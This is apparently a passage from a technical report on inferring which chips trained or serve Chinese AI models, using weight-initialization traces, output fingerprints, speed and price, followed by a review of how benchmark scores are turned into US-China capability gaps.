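That figure is slightly cautious. If the chance results follow the usual bell curve, the best of 6 trillion would be a little over 7 sigma, and the probability that any of them passes 8 is about 0.4%. Luck can't explain the best scores for the six Blackwell models, which run from 49 to 1,385 sigma, or any of the individual tests that DePue reports, none of which scored below 20 sigma.

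The last step guards against mistaking a chance match for a real one. The best of 6 trillion candidates will always score well on the weights used to choose it, even if it is wrong. Only that candidate is tested on new weights, so if it is wrong, it should score close to zero.

A high score doesn't show that the interpretation is right, because any other kind of chip that used 303,104 threads in the same way would score as well as a B200.

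### Results for the Chinese models

The table gives the readings for the four companies that appear to have switched to Blackwell. The method can only narrow V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 down to Hopper, but Unemployment Labs notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot themselves named the H800 as the chip for those models.

| Company | Model | Released | SMs | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper |
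| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 132 | Hopper |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
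| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

The six Blackwell readings may come from only five separate training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with further post-training.

DeepSeek's two V4 models match different chips, so the company seems to have used at least two kinds of Blackwell machine. Moonshot probably did too. Six weeks before K3, it released Kimi K2.7-Code, which uses weights from the Hopper period but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later, on newer hardware.

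K2.7-Code also shows how a reading can be out of date. If Moonshot had done all of that model's later training on Blackwell without adding a new part, the whole model would still match Hopper. The trace points to the chips used to create the original weights, even if a lab keeps improving the model for years.

It's hard to tell which companies have not switched to Blackwell. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. These companies may have had no Blackwell chips when they started those models, or may have had some and used them for other work. The readings don't cover models they have started since or haven't released.

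### Tests on real chips

DePue also tried to reproduce the starting values on physical hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the test used a B300 and 469 rows of weights. According to Darth Sahara, the B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very close matches, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. An H100 could not reproduce the starting values.

The highest score that DePue reports, 1,385 sigma, probably comes from the 469 perfectly matching rows. A perfect match on n values scores about √n sigma, so these rows would score 1,386 if V4-Flash's rows are 4,096 numbers long, which is a common length.

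For DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 could not. V3 is a good control because both models come from the same lab. If some quirk of DeepSeek's software made its weights look as if they were produced on Blackwell chips, V3 might well have shown it too.

DePue tested Kimi K3 on a rented GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows. Thirteen is far fewer than 469, but each row has thousands of numbers, so the match could not be accidental.

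A test on the physical chip confirms that it behaves as the calculation assumes. The test can't distinguish between chips with the same number of SMs, so the match on a B300 is equally good evidence for a B200.

### Known cases

Developers had publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models that Unemployment Labs examined, and the method's results matched every time. These 24 models are a much better test than the two Tencent models in *Whack-a-Chip*. But a method that was wrong 10% of the time would get 24 out of 24 right about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out an occasional mistake.

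How reassuring the result is also depends on the mix of chips. If 23 of the 24 models used Hopper, a method that always returned "Hopper" would be right 23 times. At least one of the models used Blackwell. Nvidia reported using the GB200 for one phase of training Nemotron-3 Ultra, and the method correctly gives 152 SMs for that model.

DePue could have looked up which chips were used in these cases in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did with Tencent. This matters less here, because knowing the chip doesn't help much with finding a seed that reproduces thousands of numbers. Anyone who has the seed can also repeat the calculation.

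Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialized AI chips, which were very likely Huawei's. DePue found no Nvidia trace in the model's weights, which is consistent with Meituan's account. But the missing trace is weaker evidence than a match would be, because some models trained on Nvidia chips have no readable trace either.

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Meituan secretly created LongCat-2.0 on Nvidia chips, and the method can detect traces of the chip in 70% of models created that way. Finding no trace reduces the chance to 7% (0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8)). That's a useful reduction, but most of the evidence that Meituan used Huawei chips still comes from other sources.

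### Could AMD chips have left the same trace?

DePue identified one other chip, AMD's MI300X, that could produce the Blackwell layouts. An operator can configure the MI300X to use only 148 or 152 of its processing blocks, called compute units. Owen reports that DePue's team tried this and got the same layouts as on Blackwell.

Nvidia and AMD chips carry out one of the calculations very slightly differently, which the team used to tell them apart. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they found 377 values for which the two vendors' chips give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for V4-Flash. The other 14 values matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them.

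The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. It needs many intact starting values because the vendors' results rarely differ, and K3 has only 13 surviving rows.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those five because a lab would have had to set up its cluster in an unusual way. This is probably right, though the argument is a little weaker for the models that match 152 SMs. An MI300X has 304 compute units, exactly twice 152, and AMD lets customers partition the chip. A lab that split every chip in half might get the 152 layout without aiming for it. But partitioning is mainly for small jobs, and it would be a strange way to train a model as large as Kimi K3.

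It would also be a strange coincidence if four companies had moved from Nvidia's Hopper to AMD within a year and all picked settings that match Nvidia's newest chips.

If a lab did use AMD, the legal question would change slightly. The MI300X needs a US licence for export to China, as Blackwell does, but unlike Blackwell it could qualify for case-by-case review. Its peak 16-bit speed of 1,307 TFLOP/s gives it a total processing performance of about 20,900, just under the ceiling of 21,000 for that review, and its memory bandwidth is also low enough.

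Some Chinese chips can also run versions of PyTorch, and one of them might in principle use the same number of threads, but DePue did not identify one that does. For V4-Flash, such a chip would also have to reproduce Nvidia's arithmetic.

### From starting values to training

The trace shows which chip created the weights, but a lab can create weights on one machine and train them on another. DePue says the result is evidence that the labs trained on Blackwell, but not proof.

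Much of the coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned Blackwell GPUs*, is one example. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, also opens by saying that the labs trained their models on restricted chips, but later adds that they may not have trained them entirely on Nvidia hardware.

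Still, the chips that create a model's initial weights are probably usually the ones that train it. Training software normally creates the weights on the machines that will train them, since a very large model doesn't fit on one machine. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5,600 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, about as much as thirty B200s can hold. A lab could create them piece by piece on a single chip and then copy them elsewhere, but it would rarely have a reason to.

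The 24 known cases are direct evidence on whether labs create weights on one chip and train them on another. Developers usually disclose the chip they trained on, while the method detects the chip that created the weights. If labs often used different chips for the two steps, the detected chip should have differed from the disclosed one in some of these cases.

The main reason for doubt is that Chinese labs have more mixed hardware than most. Blackwell chips are scarce for them, so a lab might start training a model on a few rented ones and move it to a larger Hopper cluster, or switch chips when a rental contract ends. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-3 Ultra ties the GB200 to one phase of training, which shows that a single chip name may cover only part of a model's training. Labs can also do post-training on any chip without changing the trace.

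It's very likely that most of these labs did a large part of their pre-training on Blackwell. This is less certain for any one model, and it's even less certain that a given lab used only Blackwell.

### Renting chips abroad

The weights don't show where the chips were or how the lab got them. A chip in Malaysia leaves the same traces as one in Inner Mongolia, whether the lab bought it, rented it or got it from a smuggler.

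Renting chips abroad is a serious possibility for all four companies. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Wu said this a few days before the US government announced its new rule on remote access, so at best he was describing the rules before that change. The article also reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

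The region had enough capacity. Owen cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. A cluster of 3,000, about the size DePue estimates for the largest run, would be around 1% of that.

Smuggling is also possible, at least for DeepSeek. The Information reported in December 2025 that smugglers had taken chips to China for the company. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. DePue's results don't favor smuggling or the other explanation, since either would leave Blackwell traces in the V4 models.

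### How many chips the runs needed

Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of each training run, assuming that each lab trained its model on the same kind of chip that produced the released weights. The estimates use the formula from the previous section, with 35% utilization and a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash).

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
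|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The best estimates total between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Early coverage gave higher figures. Darth Sahara's article of 13 November gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 in total. Three days later, SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026) repeated the total, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. DePue seems to have lowered the estimates after publication, so any citation of them should include the version date.

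The number of training tokens may explain the change for K3. Two thousand chips for three months and 3,000 chips for two months both come to about 180,000 chip-days. At 35% of a B200's 16-bit peak, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train K3's 104 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. With the 35 trillion tokens that Cunningham assumed, the same run would need 3,600 to 5,400 chips, and the early figure of 4,500 is in the middle of that range. Moonshot hasn't published the token count, so neither estimate is clearly better.

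DePue applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. This test is nearly circular, because V3's own figures imply a utilization of 35%, so a calculation that assumes 35% will return roughly the right number of chips for V3. The match doesn't show that the labs reached 35% on Blackwell, which was newer and less familiar to them.

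The cost estimates assume somebody bought the chips. DePue used about $70,000 per chip, based on the reported price of ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia, which puts the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million and all five at more than $500 million. A lab that rented chips would have paid far less for the run. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, K3's 180,000 chip-days would cost about $17 million. DePue also suggests that the labs' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions, but the weights provide no evidence for or against this.

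These are all estimates of what training would have required, and none comes from the trace. If a lab created its weights on Blackwell chips but trained them on other chips, it could have used very few Blackwells.

### Repeating the study

DePue published code and samples of the weights, so others can repeat parts of the work. SecurityLab reported that nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings as of 16 November.

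Some of the checks are cheap, because the models' weights are public and anyone can rent a single B300 for an hour. With the published seed, an outside researcher could regenerate the V4-Flash rows on it and count how many match. Doing the same on an H100 would test the claim that Hopper can't reproduce them. Neither test requires trusting DePue's account of the search, because a wrong seed would not reproduce 445 rows exactly.

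Repeating the search itself takes more work but would answer different questions, the most useful being how often the method fails. A blind test on fifty models with known hardware, including many Blackwell models, would show how many the method misreads and how many it can't read at all. The share of unreadable models would show how much evidence a missing trace provides.

Replication is more urgent because the method may not work for long. A developer who knows about it can avoid leaving the trace. In February 2026, a US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from its next model before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. When V4 came out in April, its weights still matched Blackwell, so DeepSeek either didn't know about this sign or didn't care. Labs that start new models after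 November 2026 could have read DePue's report, so a missing trace in those models will mean less than it does in LongCat-2.0.

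## Inferring the chip from a running model's answers, speed and price

Analysts can examine a model's weights only if the lab releases them, and many models are available only as a paid service. Anyone can still send requests to such a service, compare its answers with those from known types of chip, and record its speed and price. These are clues about the chip that runs the model, not the one that trained it.

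### Why chips give different answers

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every addition, and the total depends on the order of the additions. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) give the example of a machine that rounds to whole numbers and has to add 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The exact sum is 101.3.

| Order | First addition | Second addition |
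|---|---|---|
| 100.4 + 0.4, then 0.5 | 100.8, rounded to 101 | 101.5, rounded to 102 |
| 0.4 + 0.5, then 100.4 | 0.9, rounded to 1 | 101.4, rounded to 101 |

Real chips round much more finely, but a language model does billions of additions for each token. The chip's circuits partly determine the order of these additions. According to Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), an A100 adds up products in groups of eight in bfloat16, and software can't change this. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026), a calculation that should give exactly 1 gives 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

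*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by running one matrix multiplication on an A100 and an AMD MI210. When the chips used their matrix circuits, 95% of the 15,552 results differed, but all of them agreed when both chips added the numbers one at a time in the same order.

Most of these differences don't change the text the user sees. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and a tiny difference matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token changes, the rest of the answer can change with it, so long answers diverge more often. In tests by Fuadi and colleagues, one model's answers averaged about a dozen tokens, and 93.5% of them were identical on the two chips. Another model wrote answers of 1,024 tokens, and only 34% were identical.

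### Identifying the chip from probabilities

Zhang and colleagues first released their paper in November 2024, and it is the origin of this method for language models. They tried two ways of choosing inputs:

- *Border inputs* are images that a program adjusts until the model labels them differently on two chips, for example as a cat on one and a dog on the other. This worked for image models but was too unstable for language models.
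- *Random words* work better for language models. The researchers asked a model to continue a list of random words, so that many tokens were about equally good choices. They recorded the model's scores for the leading candidates and trained a classifier to recognize each chip's pattern.

The second method works only if the analyst can run the same model on every candidate chip and the service returns the scores or probabilities along with the text.

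With full access to the model, the classifier's hardest test was to distinguish 18 combinations of three Nvidia chips, two number formats and three attention programs. It was right 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. It made no mistakes when the model ran in bfloat16, but was right only 68% of the time in FP16, another 16-bit format. In simpler tests, such as telling an A100 from an A6000, it was right every time.

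Some of the high scores may reflect how the servers were set up rather than which chip they used. In one test, the classifier scored 97% at telling four kinds of server apart, but the AMD server split the model across two chips, the H100 server used four, and the other two used eight each. The classifier could have learned to recognize these arrangements instead of differences in the chips' arithmetic.

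Zhang and colleagues report accuracy of up to about three times chance without full access to the model. In these tests, the classifier had to identify number formats, not chips, in models it hadn't seen during training. Its average accuracy on language models ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is very weak evidence that anyone could identify the chip behind a closed model.

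Many Chinese labs release their weights, so analysts often have full access to the model, but getting probabilities from the service is harder. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections to models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, and found that only 23% returned probabilities. Those connections returned between 5 and 20 probabilities per token, while Zhang and colleagues used 256 in their main tests.

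### Identifying the chip from text alone

Wimbauer and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need probabilities. They set up 30 systems using three Nvidia chips (the H100, A100 and L4), four programs for serving models and six attention programs. They sent each system prompts designed to produce close decisions, including yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times.

Close decisions are useful because small errors change their probabilities most. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

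The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always chooses the most likely one, and the classifier identified the chip every time. It needed as few as 113 prompts to identify the chip and both kinds of software. But the classifier had already seen answers from the same 30 systems, so this was close to looking them up in a list.

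At higher temperatures, the classifier identified the chip 58% to 78% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. These results needed 50 answers to each prompt. When the researchers trained the classifier at one temperature and tested it at another, accuracy fell to between 34% and 42%. An analyst should set the temperature to zero if the service allows it.

### Software, number formats and batch size

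Many things besides the chip can change a model's answers. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared outputs from an A100 and an H100, first with the same settings and then with one setting changed. The table gives the second difference as a multiple of the first.

| Setting changed | While reading the prompt | While generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit number format | 26.7 | 21.0 |
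| Attention program | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |

Changing the number format or the program that computes attention could alter a model's outputs far more than replacing A100s with H100s. Updates to Nvidia's software can also matter. Moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

Analysts can test for some of these causes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that detects 4-bit formats almost perfectly from 300 tokens by checking a service's text against a trusted copy of the model. The service and the copy must use the same random seed when choosing tokens.

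Batch size is harder to control because it depends on how many other people are using the service. Zhang and colleagues found that they needed separate reference data for each common batch size. In Cankaya's tests, though, batch size did not affect how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An analyst could therefore send long prompts and look only at the first token of each answer.

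Even a perfect match may not identify the exact product. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results from an H200 and two versions of the H100. Cankaya didn't test the H800 and H20, but they belong to the same generation and might well match too. For questions about export controls, the method therefore has much the same weakness as code written for Hopper, because it may not distinguish between chips of the same generation.

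Chips of the same generation can also give different outputs. The A40 and A100 are both Ampere chips, but Cankaya found that their outputs differed about as much as those of an A100 and an H100. Nvidia's software probably chooses different kernels for the two chips, which may explain the difference. The matrix circuits may not be the cause, because Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, found that the matrix circuits of the RTX 3060, a gaming card closely related to the A40, behave identically to the A100's.

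### Tests on Chinese chips

None of these fingerprinting studies included a Chinese AI chip. This is a serious gap because a classifier can identify only the chips it was trained on. One trained on the H100, A100 and L4 would label every Ascend chip as one of those three.

The nearest result is for Alibaba's Yitian-710, a general-purpose server processor. *FloatDoor* (2026) included it among 23 platforms and found that rounding differences inside a model could be used to tell nearly all of them apart.

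In a study with a different purpose, Fu and colleagues ran four models on an Ascend 910 and three Nvidia chips. Changing the other requests in the batch moved the probabilities by almost the same amount on all four chips, so the size of this variation can't identify an Ascend. A fingerprint would have to come from the pattern of the values, which the study didn't compare between chips.

*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared output values by running 100,000 artificial models, built from pieces of real ones, on five platforms. Of the models that ran on all five, 5.1% gave noticeably different results on an Ascend 910B than on an H200, compared with 0.2% for AMD's MI300X. Faulty software was part of the reason. The researchers found 13 operations that gave wrong results on Ascend, including one that returned 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.

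This suggests that Ascend chips may be easier than AMD chips to distinguish from Nvidia's. But a fingerprint based on faults would stop working once Huawei fixed them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, as a separate codebase that changes quickly, so reference data for Ascend could go out of date within months.

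Number format is another clue. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes the Ascend 910 as using 8-bit integers where Nvidia's Hopper would use FP8. If a lab releases a model in FP8 but its own service appears to run it in 8-bit integers, the lab may be serving it on Ascend 910s. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia chips can also use 8-bit integers.

DeepSeek would be a good first test case because it has released serving software for both Blackwell and the Ascend 950 and says it uses Ascend for some of its traffic. Researchers could run the same model on both chips, record the answers to a few hundred prompts at temperature zero, and compare them with answers from DeepSeek's service. If the service uses both chips, repeated requests should produce two groups of answers, and the sizes of the groups would roughly indicate each chip's share. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek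 has kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, which would remove one source of confusion. The missing parts of DeepSeek's software could still make the answers differ even when the chip is the same.

### One model, many providers

Different companies often serve the same open-weight model, and its test scores can vary widely between them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports scores for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with only the provider changed. Hugging Face puts the range at roughly 0% to 85% and attributes the gap to differences in how providers run the model, including their hardware.

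There is little sign that hardware caused much of it. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Some providers refused requests when they received too many, and others returned empty or truncated answers. A model that gets 80% of questions right would score 40% if half of its answers never arrived.

The results for individual providers fit this explanation. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the test covered 15 providers, and Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. Epoch AI lists both among the providers that returned empty or cut-off answers. Fireworks had the same problem when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, but scored much higher, around 80%, through its own connection, presumably on the same chips.

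Hardware can affect scores by a smaller amount. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes a study by Yuan and colleagues of 12 setups with different chip types, chip counts and batch sizes. Accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, or about three problems, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Since the setups differed in more than chip type, the study doesn't show how much chip type alone contributed.

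### Speed

Memory bandwidth sets a rough limit on how fast a chip can generate text. If a model uses 40 billion weights for every token and stores each in 8 bits, the chip has to read 40 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so its limit is about 84 tokens a second. The table shows how other arrangements would change the limit for a single user.

| Arrangement | Tokens per second, at most |
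|---|---|
| One H100 | 84 |
| One H100, with 4-bit weights | 168 |
| Two H100s sharing the work | 168 |
| One H100, with a model of 17 billion weights | 197 |
| One B200 | 200 |

An outsider who measured 160 tokens a second couldn't tell which of the last four arrangements produced that speed. Some services can also exceed the limit by having a small model guess several tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. A provider can also put many users on each chip to save money, which slows the service for everyone.

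Timing tests on known hardware show how much software affects speed. Fuadi and colleagues found that one model took about three times as long on the same AMD chip when they switched most of its arithmetic from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. The artificial models in Wen and colleagues' study took 412 hours on the Ascend 910B and 289 on the H200, and the researchers attributed the gap mainly to Huawei's software being slow to start. A Mac desktop finished in 277 hours, faster than the H200, so these times are a poor guide to the chips' power.

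DeepSeek's published operating figures show a large speed difference between Ascend and a competing chip, but an outsider would see only one speed and wouldn't know the settings behind it. Changes over time are more informative. If a service suddenly became twice as fast at every hour of the day and its answers at temperature zero also changed, the provider would probably have installed new chips or new software. If only the speed changed, the provider might just have added more of the same chips.

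### Price

Price is weaker evidence than speed because the provider can set it at any level. An H800 that costs $2 an hour to rent and generates 1,850 tokens a second, the average DeepSeek once reported, produces about 6.7 million tokens an hour, so the chip costs about $0.30 per million tokens. If another lab charged $0.15 for a model of similar quality, it might have cheaper or faster chips, better software, a model with half as many active parameters, or investors willing to cover a loss.

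DeepSeek V4 was priced well below comparable models served in the United States. DeepSeek reportedly served it on the Ascend 950, but Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the low price came from the chips, from DeepSeek running its own service, or from subsidized capacity. A low price is therefore very weak evidence that a model runs on Ascend chips unless an analyst can rule out the other explanations.

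### Why the answers don't identify the training chip

A model's answers and benchmark scores don't identify the chip that trained it. The rounding differences in an answer come from the machine running the model, so a fingerprint of Fireworks' GLM-4.6 service is evidence about Fireworks' chips, not Z.ai's. A fingerprint of Z.ai's own service would be evidence about a Chinese lab's hardware, but only for inference. Benchmark scores don't identify the training chip because a lab can reach the same score on slower chips by using more of them or training for longer.

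Hardware can affect what a model learns. Fuadi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model to imitate a larger one, using the same random seeds. The larger model ran on Nvidia chips for one copy and on AMD chips for the other. The two copies then gave different answers to 431 of the about 14,000 questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But nothing about those answers is known to be typical of AMD or Nvidia. The researchers could see the effect only because they had both copies to compare, while outsiders have just one copy of a Chinese lab's model.

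## Measuring capability trends from papers and open models

Benchmark scores are the main evidence of how capable Chinese models are, though they are poor evidence about chips. Analysts often convert the scores into a time lag, reporting, for example, that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, partly because the gap varies by skill and partly because analysts calculate it differently.

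### Turning scores into months

The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a test and collect scores on it for models from both sides.
2. Find each model's release date.
3. Take the follower's best score and find the first day on which one of the leader's models had reached it. The gap is the time from that day to some later date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones using the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis places models from different years. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

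The "later date" in step 3 makes a large difference. Raschka also gives a gap of 64 days, counted to 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting to that date gives 52 days. All three numbers are correct. The two smaller ones measure how long Moonshot took to match an existing model. The 93-day figure measures how old the best open model's level of ability is today, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

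Comparing models over several years is also difficult because once every good model scores close to 100% on a test, analysts need a harder one, and scores on the two can't be compared directly. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* sets the best result of each period to 100 and scores the other models relative to it. In the first period, Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out much later, got 94.1, just behind GPT-4o's 95.5. These scores can be compared within a period, but not between periods.

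### Cybersecurity figures

Several groups measure hacking ability separately because governments care a lot about it. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 points. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the closed models on either side of it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, with 157 points, and GPT-5.5 from April, with 162.

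Epoch AI counted the gap to October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Counting to the announcement would give a gap of only about four months. The scores are also close enough for small errors to matter, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of them come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far one model trails another by comparing their release dates. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, the previous Z.ai model, four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks against a company network. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations.

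Lee and Barry published a week before Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, which puts the gap at four or five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

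CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each benchmark task. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

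This method lets CAISI compare models whose tests only partly overlap, so CAISI can keep using old results. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, and V4 Pro's individual scores fit that assumption badly.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
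| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on mathematics but was far behind it on hacking. Opus 4.6 is a leading American model released about two months before V4 Pro. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and the overall gap would have been smaller with more weight on mathematics.

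CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found a similar split. The model's overall ability was like that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, while its hacking ability was like that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 browser-hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. A few days earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Both results can be right, because a model can write answers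 that people like and still be poor at hacking.

The joint assessment estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark and did not express the capability gap in months. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in the joint assessment and 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points may come from the test setup.

The table collects the main figures.

| Evaluator | Model | Subject | Gap | Counted to |
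|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas | 8 months | Release, April |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months | Release, June |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months | Release, June |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months | Release, June |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | October |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months | 3 December |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4–5 months | Release, October–November |

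### What distorts the scores

Labs choose which results to publish, and they tend to choose flattering ones. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing any results and measured a lag of eight months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the text of DeepSeek's paper puts V4 about three to six months behind, a larger gap than its benchmarks suggested.

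*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Questions and answers from public tests can end up in training data, which would explain some of the difference. Labs can also tune their models for a public test without seeing its answers.

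Outside evaluators can underrate a model by running it badly. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also ran the models on its own servers and first reproduced some of the labs' published scores, which guards against the provider problems that distorted the GLM-4.6 results. AISI says its setup probably underestimated open models slightly. Even so, the difference between a two-month gap on a lab's own tests and an eight-month gap on CAISI's is too large for settings to explain.

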